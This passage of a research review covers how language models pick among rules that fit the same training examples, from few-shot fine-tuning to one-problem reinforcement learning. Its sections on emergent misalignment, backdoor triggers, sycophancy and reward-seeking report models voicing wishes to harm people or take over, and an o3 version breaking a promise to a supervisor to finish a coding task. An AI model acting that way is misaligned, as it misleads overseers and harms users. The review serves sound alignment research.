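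To over-correct by pushing the chemistry cut-off below its proper place, the overseer has to label some acceptable questions "refuse". These labels are wrong under the rule she wants, so the guarantees for correctly labelled examples no longer apply, and the assistant will turn away some people it should have helped.

### How much knowledge is enough?

Real overseers know something about the learner's bias, but the most pessimistic of these results assume they know nothing. An overseer who knows that the 50 preferred exceptions are all among 200 requests that mention an emergency needs only 200 labels, even if she doesn't know exactly which requests are the exceptions.

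But this sort of knowledge has to be nearly certain. Suppose she is 90% sure that the 50 are among those 200, and otherwise they could be anywhere. With 200 labels, she can be 90% confident that the learner has adopted "never". She needs 998 labels to be 99% confident.

Knowing how the learner groups inputs helps much more. So far, a "don't" label on one request has had no effect on the others. Suppose instead that the learner sorts requests into 20 equal groups, such as all those from people who say they are couriers, and allows or forbids each group as a whole. Then 20 "don't" labels, one for each group, teach "never", whatever the learner preferred at first. If the overseer doesn't know what the groups are, she can label 117 random requests and have at least a 95% chance of covering all 20.

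Pretrained language models probably group requests by something like their meaning, which may be the main reason they need fewer labels than the worst case. This helps least with rare groups, which randomly chosen examples can easily miss. The learner's groups may also differ from the overseer's. If the learner treats requests in Welsh, or requests inside a piece of code, as a separate group and the overseer doesn't anticipate this, her labels won't cover that group.

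The overseer needs some assumption of this kind however many examples they label. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) presents a theory in which a learner is shown some of the requirements of an intended objective but must satisfy all of them. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the observed requirements relate to the unobserved ones.

Overseers can try to find out a model's bias by experiment or try to control it. For *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), researchers wrote the entire pretraining corpus of a model that plays short text games, because the prior of an ordinary pretrained model is hidden. In these games, the usual tool for an obstacle works 80% of the time, so a failure could be bad luck or a sign that the rule has changed. Because the researchers knew the prior, they could calculate that in one case an ideal player would try the usual tool twice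 before switching to the other. Nobody can do this for a commercial model, because its corpus is too large for anyone to have designed.

A less drastic approach is to add a stage of training that shapes the bias before fine-tuning begins. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a description of their intended behaviour. After identical fine-tuning, two models could have different values, depending on which description their documents had discussed. Models with different earlier training can therefore learn different rules from the same labels, and the overseer can influence which rule a model learns. However, the documents are also training data, and she can't be sure in advance how the model will generalise from them.

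## Which rule do large language models infer when several fit the examples?

An overseer who doesn't know a model's bias can measure part of it by giving the model labelled examples that fit two rules equally well, then testing it on examples where the rules give different answers. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the labels could mark either sentiment or topic. A positive restaurant review gets a 1 if the model goes by sentiment and a 0 if it goes by topic. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment.

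If a learner had no preference among the rules, one training example that fits only the intended rule would be enough to identify it. Language models can need many more such examples, and the number depends on their earlier training.

### Early experiments with ambiguous examples

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, trained the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". No sentence in the other class had either feature. The model could therefore learn a rule about grammar or one about word order, but only the grammatical rule gave the right label in the test sentences.

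The researchers pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Versions with little pretraining could learn a grammatical rule when it was the only one that fitted the examples, but they strongly favoured surface features when a rule based on those also fitted. In such cases, the published version followed the grammatical rule with some regularity. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that only the grammatical rule fitted. The published version needed few or none of these to adopt the grammatical rule reliably, and versions with less pretraining generally needed more.

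If the candidate rules give different answers on one training sentence in 1,000, a model that goes by word order still gets 99.9% of the training set right, and a large network can memorise the rest as exceptions.

Si and colleagues put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. They compared a basic version of GPT-3 with one that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the basic version tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version relied on meaning.

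The researchers also tried to make the instruction-trained version use a feature other than the obvious one, such as the length of a text. Without help, it followed that feature on an average of 30.5% of test cases across all tasks. Disambiguating examples in the prompt raised this to 51.6%, about what a model with no preference would score. An instruction that named the feature raised it to 54.7%, and a short written explanation after each example raised it to 64.3%. These are old models, and current ones follow instructions far better, but the results show that a strong bias can outweigh correct examples.

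In *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues tested whether large language models have the preference for short programs that Hernández-Orallo and Telle's theory assumes. For each of eight rules, written in a programming language with seven instructions, they worked out the shortest teaching set for a learner with this preference. Each set had one to three examples. One rule turns every string that starts with 0 into 011 and every string that starts with 1 into 1, and its only teaching example is "0 becomes 011". A person might equally conclude from this example that the rule is to add 11 to the end.

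The researchers gave these teaching sets to several GPT models and to 30 people, then added more examples. GPT-3 did about as well as the people or better, and did worse on longer programs. This fits a preference for simple rules, although longer programs may also just be harder to carry out.

### Insecure code and general malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. At least two rules fit these examples: writing flawed code but otherwise behaving as before, or acting against people's interests in general. The examples are all about code, so the way to test which rule the model learned is to ask it about other subjects. In its answers to such questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent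 misalignment.

How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original team had picked to show interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of bad advice in any one of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same areas didn't produce it. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples were bad, but for code it appeared only when 75% were.

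It took only about 120 examples of secure code to bring the rate of misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code down to 0.1%. A similar number of examples of good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought it down to 0.5%. Examples from one area therefore changed behaviour in others, for better as well as for worse, as if the model treated these areas as one group.

Other models don't always react like GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned with one random seed (the number that sets the randomness in training) but not with another, so the same model inferred different rules from the same examples.

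In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the coding task after eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples, with no significant sign of wider misalignment, which appeared as training continued. The further examples moved the model from something close to the narrow rule towards the broad one, even though both rules fit them. In the classical theory, such examples make no difference.

Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than bad code, and it works on smaller models too. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that misaligned answers rose from 0% to 41% in Llama-3.3-70B after training on risky financial data. The rates are hard to compare across studies because other AI models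 score the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rates shift substantially when a different model scores the same answers.

Harmless examples can also have such effects. Betley and colleagues call the wider phenomenon "weird generalisation", in which a few hundred narrow examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, a model trained to give outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for badly tuned recorders, and these models also became somewhat misaligned.

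### Why the broad rule often wins

A model that is bad only at code has to separate code from everything else and behave differently there. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a model that becomes bad in general can fit the examples with a smaller change to its weights, and the fit survives small disturbances better. Like the SVM that started from pretrained weights, these language models seem to adopt the nearest rule that fits, which is often a general one.

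Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrow solution by using different learning rate schedules. None produced a meaningfully better-behaved model for the same fit to the training data.

Pretraining may make the general rule easier to learn. The text that models learn to predict contains many malicious and sarcastic characters, so a model has to represent them. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models improved their behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant patterns of activity before any fine-tuning, which suggests that they are a cause of the misalignment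 and not just an effect of it. Even so, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes why models generalise so broadly as an open question.

### How an added instruction changes what the examples teach

In October 2025, two research groups published the same remedy, inoculation prompting, under the same title. The overseer keeps the answers in the training set as they are but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. After training, she leaves the instruction out.

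Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to a set of short maths questions in Spanish, all in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 wrote in Spanish and in capitals, even on other subjects. When every training prompt told the model that it always speaks Spanish, the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

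Without the added instruction, every training example contradicts the rule "answer in English". Adding the instruction makes the examples also fit the rule "use capitals, and use Spanish when told to", which is close to what the model does already. The overseer has made the training set more ambiguous rather than adding disambiguating examples, and the model's bias then favours the rule she wants. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation: the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

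The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues began each training prompt by telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tests and the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to flaws that an overseer could easily overlook. In one of their training sets, a user proposes an answer to a maths problem, and the model praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the solution. The user is always right, so the examples fit both "check the answer" and "agree with the user". Most training prompts that asserted the user was correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later.

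The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. An instruction to "behave" as if the solution was correct worked well, but one to "respond" as if it was correct did much worse. An overseer can narrow down the possible instructions by trying them on the untrained model, because those that bring out more of the unwanted behaviour there tend to work better. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested. In the fifth, no instruction brought out the behaviour before training, so this method could not help choose between them.

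Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour from the model. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out broad misalignment. The overseer also has to know roughly what to inoculate against. For a model that misbehaved only after a secret trigger, instructions that mentioned "an unusual token" without saying which were enough, but instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

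### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can score well by following either of two rules. It can do what its users and developers intend, or it can work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both rules lead to the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. If the grader makes a mistake, training favours the second rule. More labels from the same grader can't rule out the second rule, because every one of them fits it.

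Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what a model believed about the grader by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of synthetic documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders want honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and company leaders want the task finished. If the model follows its developers, the first copy should be more honest, and if it follows the grader, the second copy should be.

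The researchers did this with an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run trained capabilities only, with no safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
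|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew, on average, in tests where the two parties disagreed only about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When neither party was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please one known party. The method mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests, possibly because the training had not worked well. In the promise test, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

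More varied training may make this problem worse. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, training that is diverse enough can lead to reward-seeking even if it is very unlikely at first. Variety normally helps an overseer by ruling out unwanted rules that work only in a narrow range of cases, but it can't rule out a rule that earns a high score everywhere.

### Changing the bias before fine-tuning

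In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave the way their pretraining text describes AI systems. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. For some models, they removed most discussion of AI or added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behave well or badly when the stakes are high. Each model then played an AI assistant and chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one.

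| Pretraining text | Questions that the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the difference remained after fine-tuning, which used the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers for every model. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. But this took 7.5 million documents, about 2,800 for each of 2,671 questions. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so models don't simply copy the behaviour described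 in their training text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker effects. OpenAI trained versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 of the same documents after pretraining, then used reinforcement learning to improve their maths and coding. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, documents about good behaviour improved alignment and documents about bad behaviour worsened it, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, both kinds of document had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as one trained on neither. On tasks where the models acted on their own, all three were about equally aligned on average.

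The OpenAI model was trained on about 340 million tokens of these documents, a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used. The documents were also added only after pretraining, and the model had no safety training, so the study doesn't show that the approach fails in general. But it suggests that the drop from 45% to 9% came partly from how closely the questions resembled the documents. An overseer can shift a model's bias this way on questions similar to the documents she adds, but the shift may not extend to less similar ones.

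### Can an overseer predict the rule?

Some of these biases are regular enough to predict. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, and measured how often the same trait appeared in that subject and in others. For most pairs of subjects, the two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject),

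with roughly the same *α* and *β* for all five models. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If *α* were −0.5 and *β* were 0.5, for example, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe cooking advice 31% of the time, and a rate of 84% in medicine would mean 50% in cooking.

The researchers also fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. In the median case, the prediction accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. In one exception, with extreme sports as the training subject and medicine as the other subject, *β* was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the rest.

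The usual training settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, mostly moved models along the line, so adjusting them to reduce the spread of unsafe answers also reduced the behaviour being trained. Training only the last three layers made the line for unsafe answers flatter, with a *β* of 0.37 from medicine to do-it-yourself advice, compared with 0.63 for the first three layers. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, which spread almost completely to other subjects.

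These results partly conflict with those of Schreiber and Goldstein, whose models learned most of a coding task before any misalignment appeared. The two findings could both be right if misalignment stays too rare to detect until the models have learned most of the task, but the studies also used different subjects and measures.

Mukherjee and colleagues' prediction depends on the rate in the training subject, which an overseer can measure only after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answer would be afterwards, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, used a description of the dataset and a short trial run to predict how well a model would perform after full training, and tested this on more than 1,300 runs. But a performance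 score doesn't identify the rule the model has learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared more than 100 training sequences for agents trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another, and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise.

All this helps an overseer who already has a particular trait in mind. If she worries about unsafe advice, she can estimate how far it will spread, choose which layers to train and write a suitable inoculation prompt. But the predictions about a model's character all require someone to name a trait first, and the surprises came from traits nobody had thought of. An overseer who trains a model on old bird names can measure how often it answers as if it were the nineteenth century, but only if she thinks to check. For now, identifying the rival rules is harder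 than correcting them, which may take few examples once she knows the rule, as the repair of GPT-4o with about 120 examples suggests.

Tools for examining the model's internal activity may help with the list. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning, using only the training examples and no test questions about misconduct. Of 2.1 million features, the 100 whose activity increased most included the one for morally questionable characters and three related to sarcasm. A person could read 100 descriptions and notice that something was wrong. Unlike Wang and colleagues, though, an overseer with a new training set would not already know what to look for.

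## How few examples have been enough to change a large model's behaviour?

About 120 examples of secure code were enough to repair GPT-4o after it was trained on insecure code, and researchers have changed the behaviour of other large models with a few hundred examples or even one. These counts mean little on their own because they depend on the model, the task, how the examples were chosen and what counted as success.

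### From tens of thousands of labels to 1,000

OpenAI collected tens of thousands of labels to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. People also ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned from those rankings to score new answers during reinforcement learning. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

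A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, left out the rankings and fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Judges compared its answers to open-ended prompts with those of other chatbots and found them competitive. Zhou and colleagues cautioned that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort, and that a prompt designed to trip up the model could often get a weak answer.

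They explained the result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly shows it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, 1,000 examples only have to pick out one of the relatively few kinds of writer the model can already imitate, so the counting limit on what a short list of examples can convey wouldn't be an obstacle.

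### Small sets for mathematical reasoning

In early 2025, two groups tested this hypothesis on a harder case than style. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights, to reason at length about mathematics, then tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 problems with worked solutions and raised the score from 16.5% to 57.1%. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often. They gathered solutions to the remaining problems from people and reasoning models, and kept the solutions with clear steps and frequent checks. A different set of 500 past AIME problems, with solutions by the reasoning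 model DeepSeek-R1, gave a score of 51.5%.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,029, with solutions written by Google's Gemini. They discarded badly formatted problems and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled from 50 subject areas, favouring long solutions. They trained the same model separately on these 1,000 problems and on other selections from the pool.

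| Training examples | AIME problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 8 |
| 1,000 at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

The model trained on the chosen thousand therefore solved four more problems than the one trained on a random thousand, and adding the other 58,000 examples raised the score by one more problem. With so few test problems, none of these differences is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the full set's advantage over the chosen thousand runs from −13 to +20 percentage points. Before this training, the same model scored 16.5% in Ye and colleagues' study, which averaged over 16 attempts per problem, and 26.7% in Muennighoff and colleagues' study, which took a single answer.

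A grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the chosen thousand to be correct, so the set seems unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the model to a lot of reasoning and that the examples merely activated what it had learned.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this. They gave the same 817 examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same design and number of weights but poorer mathematics and code in its pretraining data. It scored 10.0% on the AIME problems, while the newer model scored 57.1%. The number of examples needed for a task can therefore differ greatly between models.

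### One problem and two million attempts

Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer labels, because the overseer supplies only the final answer to each problem. The model attempts the problem many times, and a simple program checks each answer against the label. Li, Zou and Liu (2025) found in *LIMR* that training on 1,389 selected problems worked at least as well as training on the full set of 8,523.

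In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single geometry problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score that training on 1,209 problems produced. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times in each of about 2,000 training steps, so the one label was used to mark about two million attempts.

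Training on another problem, about the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, worked almost as well. Before this training, the model could usually do every step except the last, which was to take the cube root of 2,048 (about 12.7). The dataset's label is 12.8. Wang and colleagues tried other labels, and trained the model with no label, rewarding it only for varying its output. The table shows the best score in each run.

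| Label for the sail problem | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8 (the dataset's answer) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes guesses it) | 57.0% |
| A number the model never guesses | 64.4% |
| No label | 63.4% |

Rewarding the model for any answer in the required format, right or wrong, raised the score by 29 points, compared with 37 points for rewarding the right answer in a comparable run, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the label. Formatting alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the untrained model got nearly the same low score when a second model looked for the correct answer anywhere in its text. In one case the untrained model repeated a stray word and never reached an answer. Much of what the model learned from the single problem was to finish its solutions.

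To find promising problems, Wang and colleagues trained the model on all 1,209 and ranked them by how much its success rate on each varied during training. An overseer who needed this ranking would save no labels, because it requires labelling every problem. But the ranking did not matter much, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried individually raised the score by at least 28 points. The other two were a problem with a wrong label and one the model could almost never solve.

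The result depends much more on the model. Training on the sail problem raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on 1,209 problems did no better. The score of the general-purpose version of the small Qwen model rose from 3.2% to 43.6% with one problem, and to 57.2% with all 1,209. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen maths problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works better still.

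### Labelling only the confusing cases

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes how Google replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with between 250 and 450 from experts for identifying unsafe advertisements. This task is closer to what most overseers face than maths problems are, because it requires judgement rather than an answer that a program can check.

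First, a language model with no special training labels a large pool of advertisements. A program then groups similar advertisements and looks for places where the "safe" and "unsafe" groups overlap. Experts label only the advertisements in these overlaps, and the model trains on their labels. The cycle repeats, five or six times in these experiments, until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

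Success was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For a model with 3.25 billion weights, kappa was 55% to 65% higher than with training on the crowd labels. (A rise from 0.40 to 0.64, for example, would be 60%.) The number of labels fell by a factor of 220 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title is the largest reduction that Google says is possible.

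The labels became better as well as fewer, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the choice of cases contributed. The method also resembles the learner that finds a cut-off by asking about the middle of the remaining range, and it has a similar weakness. It looks for cases near a boundary the model already draws. If the model is confidently wrong about some rare kind of advertisement, far from any overlap, the experts may never see an example of it.

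### What larger sets still add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that small sets improve a model without getting the most out of it. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that take several steps to answer. The score *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as

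*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*),

where *b* depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. Such a curve has to flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%, but it had not done so within the range they tested.

They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. Reasoning errors fit the hypothesis poorly, because they kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 examples for mathematics and 2,700 for the multi-step questions.

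In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on 1,000 selected examples, and it scored 50% on the AIME problems. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6%.

Developers who want a finished product still use far more data than any of the small sets contain. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how a family of open models went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining. These later stages used 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). The 817 examples of Ye and colleagues were limited to 16,384 tokens each, so they totalled at most 13.4 million tokens, less than a three-thousandth as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Olmo developers wanted a model that was good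 at many things, and the small set was for one.

### Counting bits instead of examples

An example can be a single number or a solution several pages long, so the number of examples is a crude measure of how much an overseer has to tell a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure this in bits instead. In their definition, a task consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each, and a way to score the outputs. The complexity of a task *T* at a target score *δ* is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches that score on average:

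*C*(*T*_*δ*) = min {length of *P* : score of *P* ≥ *δ*}.

A program that solves school maths problems without using a trained model would presumably be very long. The shortest program may be much shorter if it can use a trained model whose weights, *θ*, don't count towards its length. The length of that shortest program is the conditional complexity, *C*(*T*_*δ* | *θ*). In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks have low complexity given a pretrained model.

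This means three ways of adapting a model can be measured on the same scale, because each amounts to a short Python script with something attached.

With a prompt, the attachment is the prompt, which may explain the task and give a few examples. With fine-tuning, the attachment is the set of training examples, and the script trains the model on them before answering any questions. In both cases the pretrained model compresses the text. A word to which it gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Examples to which the model gives a high probability therefore add little to the length.

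The third kind of program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that somebody has already trained. The smallest standard adapter for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 8,192 weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it takes 131,072 bits.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many programs of each kind on three pretrained models and kept those that no shorter program could match. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small sets of training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

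On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of those bits are the script, which takes 2,832 to 3,704 bits for prompts and training examples, leaving at most about 1,500 bits, or 190 bytes, for information about the task. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to a human translation.

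Raising Olmo3-32B's score on the maths problems by another six points, to 78.4%, took a program 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits. Even the largest programs did not do substantially better.

This is also their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. A task can have low complexity at a score of 72% and very high complexity at 95%, so a few examples can achieve a lot while more keep helping. The reply settles the dispute about the facts, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short a program has to be, or how high its score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. That makes it hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis.

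They also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on the maths problems. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. Its best score on an instruction-following test required 25 million bits. SmolLM3, a smaller open model, required 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model, to reach its best maths score, so the program in effect contained a replacement for the model. After post-training, all these scores were higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to them. Post-training reduced the length needed by a factor of at least 500.

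### What the bits leave out

These lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may always exist.

A more important limitation for an overseer is that the length measures only the finished program, not the work of finding it. The adapters for mathematics came from training on up to 395,000 examples, none of which count towards the length. The prompts needed only a handful of examples, but the researchers still had to score many candidate programs on labelled test questions to find the good ones. The teacher who knows the cut-off and the person who has to search for it differed in the same way.

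Post-training appears to reduce the information needed for a similar reason. The 45 billion tokens changed the model's weights, and the measure doesn't count information already in the weights, even though somebody had to supply it earlier. The tokens also included training questions for the same maths and instruction tests, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the effect.

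### Selecting a behaviour without excluding its rivals

A few examples can evidently select a behaviour that a model already has. This helps an overseer who wants something the model has often seen in pretraining, such as a polite answer or a careful proof. But she also wants the model to follow the intended rule rather than another that fits the same examples, and these studies weren't designed to test that. They report average scores, and a model following a different rule can get the same average.

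A judge sometimes prefers the model that gets fewer answers right. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems, then tested both on GSM8K. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the answers right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%. An overseer relying on that judge would have concluded that the LIMA examples had taught the model to answer maths questions well, when they had mostly taught it to sound like a good assistant.

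A high score can also hide odd behaviour on particular inputs. After 1,860 steps of training on the sail problem, the small Qwen model scored 74% on MATH500 and wrote normal solutions to the test problems. But on the sail problem itself, it mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of gibberish in several languages. The reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in training discouraged this.

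Task complexity can also miss a rare exception, as the single-exception class shows. Suppose all 1,000 requests for a customer's address are equally common. A very short program that always refuses scores 100% if the intended rule is "never", and 99.9% if the intended rule has one exception. At a target of 99.9%, all 1,001 rules therefore have the same low complexity. Their complexities differ only at a target of 100%, where a program for a rule with an exception needs about ten more bits to specify which request is the exception.

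There are 2^1000 ways to answer or refuse 1,000 requests, and about 2^282 of them agree with any given rule on at least 95% of the requests. The small fine-tuning sets work because a pretrained model would never learn most of these rules, but we can't tell from a score of 95% which of the others it has learned.

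## How well do people choose and label examples, and what other feedback helps?

The theory of teaching assumes a teacher who finds the most useful examples and labels them correctly. Real overseers often choose poor examples and sometimes label them wrongly. Instructions and repeated labels can fix some of these problems. For others, it helps to give the learner feedback besides labelled examples.

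### Where people start

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant laid out photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled them. They then showed some of the photographs to the robot, using as few as they thought necessary. (The robot didn't learn anything, but the participants didn't know this.)

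The smallest teaching set for this rule is the two objects closest to the boundary, one on each side, but nobody started with that pair. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. On average, people showed about eight objects.

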